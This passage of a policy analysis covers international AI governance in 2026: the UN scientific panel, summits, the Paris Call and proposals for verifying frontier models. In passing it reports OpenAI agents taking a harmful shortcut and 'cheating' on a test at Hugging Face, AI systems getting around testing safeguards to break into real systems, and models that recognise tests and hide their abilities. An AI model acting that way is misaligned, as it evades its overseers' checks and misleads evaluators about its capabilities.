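Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the second lesson places too little responsibility on OpenAI. They argue that the agents did what the company had built them to do. In their account, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so a harmful shortcut was the logical result. They would rather hold companies legally liable than treat the incident as a technical puzzle. They also object to the brief's language. The panel explains that words such as "try" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour, yet it describes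 agents that "willingly" risked getting no reward for the good of the group.

The criticism of the language is fair. The larger argument is less convincing, because poor security and badly trained agents can both contribute to the same incident. Liability would give OpenAI a stronger reason to secure its tests, but engineers would still have to work out how. AISI, which has no products to sell, had its own incident with agents on the live internet that July, so commercial carelessness cannot be the whole explanation.

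### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The resolution that created the panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which makes no binding rules.

The United States was hostile to the Dialogue at first, while China strongly supported it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, a White House official, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and the United States did not attend the launch. CSIS thought the American position greatly reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance. By the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the United States had softened its position enough to send a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

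El Salvador and Estonia chaired the session. It covered AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. Six months of consultations beforehand had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. In these, governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues.

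Governments' preference is understandable, because a ministry without engineers has little use for a debate about testing frontier models. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and the panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in major discussions on governing AI.

The two priorities, capacity and safety, overlap more than their ranking implies. A country that trains people to test AI in its own languages gains both, and the panel suggests building national and regional safety institutes. The priorities conflict more over money, because a government that spends its budget on data centres may have nothing left for evaluators.

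Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which some participants saw the session as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found the debate abstract.

The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact, and the panel's next annual report will inform it. The Dialogue has no mandate beyond that session, but the panel's members serve until early 2029. Unless the Assembly renews the Dialogue, the panel will lose its main audience well before its members' terms end. The panel could still address the Assembly directly, up to twice a year according to a United Nations transcript.

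### How far an institute's test result travels

Scientific reports could carry institutes' findings to governments that have no institute. The documents show part of one such journey.

The panel cites a 2026 paper by Folkerts and colleagues on AI agents' progress in multi-step cyberattacks to support its argument that evaluation is moving from fixed questions to working environments. The paper appears to be AISI's work, and AISI and CAISI used the same kind of test on Kimi K3. The panel then presented its report in Geneva, where all 193 member states had a seat, but the report cited the paper as an example of a method and left out the scores. Tanner and colleagues describe the American and EU statements at the Geneva session but mention no government that used the result.

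The evidence for a second link is only suggestive. The panel remarks that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might involve mobile money and local languages, and Kenya's M-Pesa task in the Network's third joint test involved a scam of this kind. But the panel gives no source for its example, and it cites academic studies rather than the joint tests for its claims about safety in languages with little training data.

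General statements reach governments more easily than detailed test results. Australia's industry department summarises the findings of Bengio and colleagues on its website, including that people can use AI for cyberattacks, and the EU told the Geneva session that the world needs a credible scientific baseline. A minister can do more with "tests may miss dangerous abilities" than with an average of 17 steps out of 32. But if an institute later found a mistake in a test, nobody could easily tell which government statements depended on that test.

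### Whether the panel is independent

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke compares the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's member governments decide its procedures and approve its summaries, and each assessment takes six to seven years. The AI panel has to write its own rules and reports every year. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the AI panel's administration, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

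Governments still appoint the panel's members, and the timing of its reports follows the Dialogue's calendar. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues asked in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) whether governments could filter what the panel publishes. The September press release partly answers this question by stating that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

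Oweke writes that governments did not want to give the panel's secretariat to the UN's digital office, which has policy interests of its own, but that office coordinates it. As a safeguard, the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

Independence from companies is harder to show. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* notes that members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the preliminary report contained no individual declarations. The report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that these gaps are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the site that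 published their article has received Omidyar money.

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, makes the more serious charge that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it has assessed. Such ties would not prove that a donor changed a finding, and the brief on Hugging Face was unflattering to OpenAI. But they are a good reason to publish every member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts.

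The panel's choice of evidence has also drawn criticism. The panel complains that developers test their own models, yet it relies heavily on developers' figures. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, traces the passage on Anthropic's Mythos model to two Anthropic pages and an article by a participant in Anthropic's security project. Often only the developers have the data, as the panel points out when it discusses access, but it could at least have marked which figures came from the company concerned.

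Critics also say the panel's work covers frontier AI and catastrophe too much and everyday harm too little. The preliminary report only partly supports this criticism, since it has whole chapters on the economy, human rights, and culture and children. The topic of the first brief is stronger evidence for it. In July the panel listed the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects, but the brief it published in September was on loss of control. An incident that summer is a reasonable explanation, though the panel has not published a method for choosing topics.

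### Two reports and one scientist in charge of both

The UN panel argues that it is needed because other assessments are limited in geography, narrow in subject or not continuous. The criticism about continuity is weak when applied to the Safety Report, which has had two full editions since January 2025. The criticism about geography is much stronger, since the Assembly that appointed the panel represents every UN member, and the panel's experts include people from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The panel also covers farming, education and neglected languages, which matter more to many governments than frontier models do.

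The two reports, however, share much of their material on the risks of advanced AI. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought this overlap had helped different international forums to converge on the same concerns. A drawback is that both reports need the time of a fairly small group of experts.

Bengio's position makes the two reports more consistent. Both describe the same dilemma for policymakers, who must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. A government that reads both will not have to reconcile two sets of basic ideas. The panel could hardly have finished a report in three months without earlier work to build on.

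The same overlap makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The panel lists the Safety Report twice in its references and relies on it for central claims, including that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. Three other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran, have the same names as contributors to the Safety Report, and Mila notes that several people from its community worked on the UN report.

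Bengio is also well known for his warnings about existential risk. He is co-president of LawZero, which works on safer AI, and Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* connects the panel's approach with those warnings. A chair can influence which questions a group asks even if every answer is sound. However, Ressa has equal rank on the panel and a very different background, and the brief on loss of control acknowledges that some experts dismiss human extinction as highly unlikely.

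The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but its preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, and does not identify who dissented or on what. Tucker and colleagues propose that the panel publish competing views with the evidence for each, and explain how it reaches decisions when members disagree. This would do more for diversity of view than replacing a co-chair would, because readers could see where 40 experts differ with Bengio and with one another.

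## Leaders' agreements, rival organisations and proposals for a new institution

The scientific reports leave decisions to governments. Leaders and ministers make some of those decisions at international meetings, and several of the institutes' tasks originated in the declarations from these meetings. The declarations are rarely binding, so their effect depends largely on whether they specify what will be produced, by whom and by when.

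### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The first two summits gave the institutes lasting work. The 2023 Bletchley summit led to the scientific report whose secretariat AISI shares, and the 2024 Seoul summit led to the Network.

The next two summits were less useful to the institutes, because neither gave them a task comparable to the Bletchley report. In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The New Delhi summit a year later produced another declaration. The Network's members met during both summits, and governments have now arranged hosts until 2028.

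In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) blame the series' informal organisation for its limited effect on policy. Each host sets the agenda with an ad hoc secretariat, so a subject can easily disappear when the summit moves to another country. They recommend a lasting secretariat, coordinated agendas, extra technical meetings and two tracks of participation, so that a bigger public event does not crowd out work on frontier models.

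### The Seoul commitments and how companies kept them

In Seoul, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, each setting thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

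The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, and the evidence is fairly good. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, but some of them may not have signed in Seoul, so the figure does not show how many of the 16 signatories kept the promise.

The promise to stop is much harder to check, because the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. If it never holds back a model, outsiders usually cannot tell whether its models are safe or its threshold is too high. An institute with early access could judge whether a company's decision fitted the test results, but it could not overrule the company.

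The commitments now matter most where the law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, as California's SB 53 does.

### What the G7 decided in May and June 2026

At a meeting in Paris on 29 May, the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2026) planned discussions that would include the Network's members and the OECD. The discussions were meant to make different frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to understand and compare.

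The OECD and the Network have complementary knowledge. A company can write in its Hiroshima report that it tests whether its models can help with cyberattacks, while the Network's guidance covers the settings that a tester should record. If the OECD added those settings to its questionnaire, readers could judge whether two companies had run similar tests. The ministers did not go into this much detail.

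The ministers' wording was cautious. Making frameworks comparable lets each country keep its own, which may explain why the United States could accept it. The ministers also wrote about "secure" AI and used "safe" only when discussing children online. They planned the discussions for France's G7 presidency, which ends in December. The United States takes over in 2027.

The G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June. On the last day they had lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. The lunch's title was "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence" (G7 Research Group, 2026).

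Access to models was a pressing subject because the other leaders had just seen that Washington could cut it off within days. On 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). After the summit, President Macron said he expected progress on wider access to American models, and there were reports of a US-led "trusted partner" programme.

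Accounts differ on what the leaders agreed about testing. Bitter quotes them as agreeing to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems, which sounds like a general commitment. Tanner and colleagues mention harmonised rules only for protecting children, and say the other AI discussions were mainly about supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. Both accounts could be right if Bitter's quotation comes from the leaders' declaration on children, but Bitter does not say which declaration it comes from.

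The leaders also wanted the G7's cyber expert group, which normally deals with the financial sector, to improve information sharing about frontier models. The passages Bitter quotes do not mention the Network, so the ministers' May plan is the clearest task the G7 gave the institutes in 2026.

### The September call for control of frontier models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led a far more ambitious effort, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which was published on 21 September with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the total reached 21 countries the next day. Komaitis's *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026) reports that more than 30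 countries, most of them European, had signed by mid-October.

The leaders pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. They made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.
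- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders' first demand, that companies adopt "mandatory" testing, is weak because a company can drop a rule it has imposed on itself. Only governments can make testing compulsory. Even the European Commission, whose president signed, has no power under the AI Act to demand a model before its release. Signatories that want mandatory testing could first change their own laws to require it.

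The first signatories included leaders from five of the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The United States and Britain, whose institutes have done most of the known government testing of unreleased models, were not among them. The leaders wanted access to new models, but the White House asked that month for new models to be withheld from AISI.

### The Paris Call, clause by clause

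On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose commitments vary widely in strength.

| Subject | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework | Signatories will establish one for evaluation and risk management, building on existing work | Who writes it, and by when |
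| Test results | They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Who decides what is sensitive |
| Repository | They will create a shared public collection of material | Who hosts it and pays for it |
| Safety standards | They will ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | What applies where no such standards exist |
| Outside testing | Developers will support it where appropriate | Who decides when it is appropriate |
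| Shutdown | Developers will be able to stop models within their control | When they must do so |
| Early warning | Signatories will work on sharing information and alerts | Who must warn whom, and how fast |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels | When the channels will open |

The signatories want the common framework to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from autonomous or misaligned models. This goes well beyond the Network's July guidance, which leaves out agents and the tendency of models to misbehave. The signatories also went further than the G7 ministers, who wanted only to make existing frameworks comparable.

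In this clause, the Network is one of several "existing networks" that can help. It already works on making methods and results comparable. The signatories also mention making them accessible to countries in different regions, which would be a larger job for a group of ten mostly rich members. The members can decide whether to treat the clause as a request.

The published findings and the repository are the most concrete promises. The repository could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and results, according to the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Canadian institute's paper on disclosure would be a good starting point for the standard format because it already lists what evaluators should report.

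A public repository could also make its tests less reliable, because developers might train new models on the published questions, deliberately or by accident. Details of successful attacks would help criminals. The exception for sensitive findings reduces these risks, but a company could misuse it to hide an embarrassing result. The signatories could make such misuse harder by listing every evaluation they run, including those whose results they keep private.

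The meaning of "strict compliance" depends on the country. In Britain, no law makes testing compulsory, so strict compliance could require a company to do very little.

The promise on outside testing is even weaker. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already gives AISI some access could sign without changing anything.

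The shutdown clause is more demanding for developers because it also covers training and internal use, which outsiders rarely see. It would not help with downloaded copies of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, because the developer no longer controls them. Developers separately acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means altering a model to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but promise no specific measure against it.

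Governments recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders, but they do not promise to pass such laws.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the Paris Call after the summer's incident at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents caused. Under the call's early-warning clause, OpenAI would be expected to share timely information if such a serious "AI control" incident happened again. But the signatories set no deadline and named no office to receive the warning, and they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

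They also want to share "precursor signals" of serious harm and to classify incidents the same way. The OECD's definitions could help with both, although they leave each country to decide which incidents are serious.

### Who signed the Paris Call and what has followed

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists 20 signatories: six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four from civil society, including Bengio's LawZero. A day later, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one company, Sakana AI, without explanation.

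Macron gave the latest totals on 23 November, saying that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He counted people, so the number of countries may be lower. Finland's president and prime minister, for example, both signed the September call.

The companies that signed included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed by 10 November, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc reports. Canada, France, Japan and the UK, four of the Network's ten members, were on the Dutch list.

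The list of urgent priorities also changed. The Canadian version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the French and Dutch versions add "verification". The addition matters because a government cannot rely on another country's promise without some way to check it, but no clause specifies who would verify what.

Two weeks later, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people attended, including representatives of AI safety institutions, according to 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independently evaluating advanced models. He wanted member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

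The Bridgetown participants also asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity, and proposed regional pools of shared computing power. The day before, the UN scientific panel had released a brief on the value of countries testing AI in their own languages. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne thought the summit had heeded the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. But the reports from Bridgetown mention no host for the Paris repository and no progress on its alert system.

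Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the UN plan. Another possible route is the G20 group of large economies, to which Britain wants to take international AI standards in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

Governments are now discussing a common framework in Paris, a multilateral one at the UN and comparable ones in the G7. The same few institutes have much of the expertise that all three efforts would need. A small institute could easily spend more time advising on frameworks than testing models, unless the organisers agree to share one set of methods.

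### China's new organisation and America's supply-chain partnership

China is setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies later that year. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

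Chinese officials present the new organisation as a way for countries to work together on innovation. Tanner and colleagues mention no role for it in testing. China's July call to pool benchmarks came from a different body, so it is not evidence that the new organisation will evaluate models.

The organisation could still affect the institutes' work. Unlike the Network, it has a signed founding agreement and plans for a permanent home, so adding a testing programme later might be fairly easy. Its members could then have Chinese-led results for a model such as Kimi K3 alongside those of AISI and CAISI. If both sides published their methods, disagreements between the results could expose mistakes. Otherwise, each government could trust the results from the side it preferred.

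The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at a meeting in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the same meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. As Tanner and colleagues describe it, Pax Silica has no testing role.

Governments can want both American chips and stricter testing of AI models. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June, and their leaders signed the call for control of frontier models in September. But a country that depends on the United States for chips may hesitate to demand access to an American company's unreleased models.

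### Whether AI needs its own inspectors

The institution proposed in September would set standards, enable verification and bring states together in a crisis. Other bodies already set standards, and the UN Security Council has discussed AI. Verification is the largest gap, because no international body has a right to inspect a frontier model.

Supporters of verification often use nuclear arms control as a model. In a July article on a letter about slowing AI development, Fortune (2026) notes that some experts favour a similar deal for AI, with verification and limits on all sides.

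Nuclear inspection works because inspectors have physical material to measure. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check the material against the declaration and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. If they find a serious problem, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

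Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI. Only a few companies make them, and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and try to verify how much computing power a developer had used for training. Computing power would be an imperfect measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount. Anyone with a model's weights can also copy it, which is not true of uranium.

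Inspectors would therefore need to test models as well, and the September proposal depends on them being able to tell when a model crosses a threshold. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Suppose states agreed to meet whenever a model succeeded at least once in ten. If a model's true success rate was 10% and each attempt was independent, the chance of a meeting would be:

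1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Two equally careful institutes testing that model would reach opposite verdicts about 45% of the time. A government that did not want a meeting could cite the favourable result. More attempts and a threshold that allows for uncertainty would help, as would the Network's experience with statistics. Models that recognise tests and hide their abilities would still be a problem.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections mainly of countries without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises accept them only at facilities they choose. A similar arrangement for AI would leave out the United States and China, where inspection would matter most. Both countries would also worry that inspectors might reveal commercial or military secrets.

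The comparison does support the point that an inspector with a legal right of access does not need to stay on good terms with the organisation it inspects. A treaty could have protected AISI from the 17-day interruption in September, but only if the United States had joined it and kept to it.

### The case for a distributed network

Komaitis supports the September call's demands for testing but doubts that AI needs a global overseer. He points to the internet, where separate organisations develop technical standards and coordinate addresses, and none runs the whole system.

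His best example is internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the initial response was uncoordinated. Governments, companies and universities then built their own response teams instead of setting up one global authority. In 1990 some of these teams created a forum to exchange information and coordinate across borders.

Komaitis wants AI institutes to develop in a similar way. An evaluator in Nairobi may notice risks in local languages or public services that one in Silicon Valley would miss, and Kenya's fraud tasks in the third joint test support this. To make the work useful elsewhere, he proposes common standards, secure ways to share information, accreditation for institutes and agreed ways to access models.

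The comparison with the internet is weakest on access. A university's security team could examine its own network after an attack, but an institute in Nairobi cannot examine an unreleased model in California unless the developer allows it. Adding more institutes would not change that. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, but his proposal still needs someone with enough power to secure access for the institutes.

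Uppsala University (2026) describes a more radical answer to this dependence, in which mid-sized economies would pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models together. Their institutes could then test at least those models without asking the US government or a private company for access. But this would be a very expensive way to get access, it would add another competitor to the race, and the partners, like any developer, would want favourable results for their own models.

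A distributed network is the better place to start. It can build on existing institutes, and a mistake by one institute is easier to spot if others can repeat its tests. Participants in the July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues generally also wanted to create independent evaluators beyond the national institutes. But a network is poorly suited to dealing with a government or developer that refuses to cooperate. That requires legal powers, held by national regulators or eventually by an international inspectorate.

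### Whether voluntary texts lack teeth

CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, criticised the Paris Call for lacking enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, because the text sets no penalty for a signatory that tests badly or ignores an incident, and several promises are so vague that it would be hard to prove anyone had broken them.

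Defenders of voluntary agreements can point to the published frameworks and the California law that followed the Seoul commitments. A treaty with the same content might have taken much longer and attracted fewer developers. But this argument works only if some governments turn the promises into law and the promises are precise enough to enforce.

Macron proposed a stronger incentive at the Bridgetown summit, where he said companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. That could influence even companies based in countries that did not sign, since few developers would want to lose European customers. The EU can already legally restrict a model that breaks the AI Act, but the Paris Call is not part of that law.

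A market condition would also be hard to enforce, because if Google still refused to sign, European governments would have to decide whether to cut their own citizens and businesses off from its models. A small country has less bargaining power, but it can still set conditions when it buys AI for itself. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that a buyer's ability to cut off a model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale".

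Governments could make such conditions more credible by asking for evidence instead of a signed commitment. A contract or law could require independent testing, incident reports by a set deadline and proof that the shutdown mechanism works. The institutes could use their existing methods to help write these requirements. A company that failed to meet them would lose the contract or access to the market.
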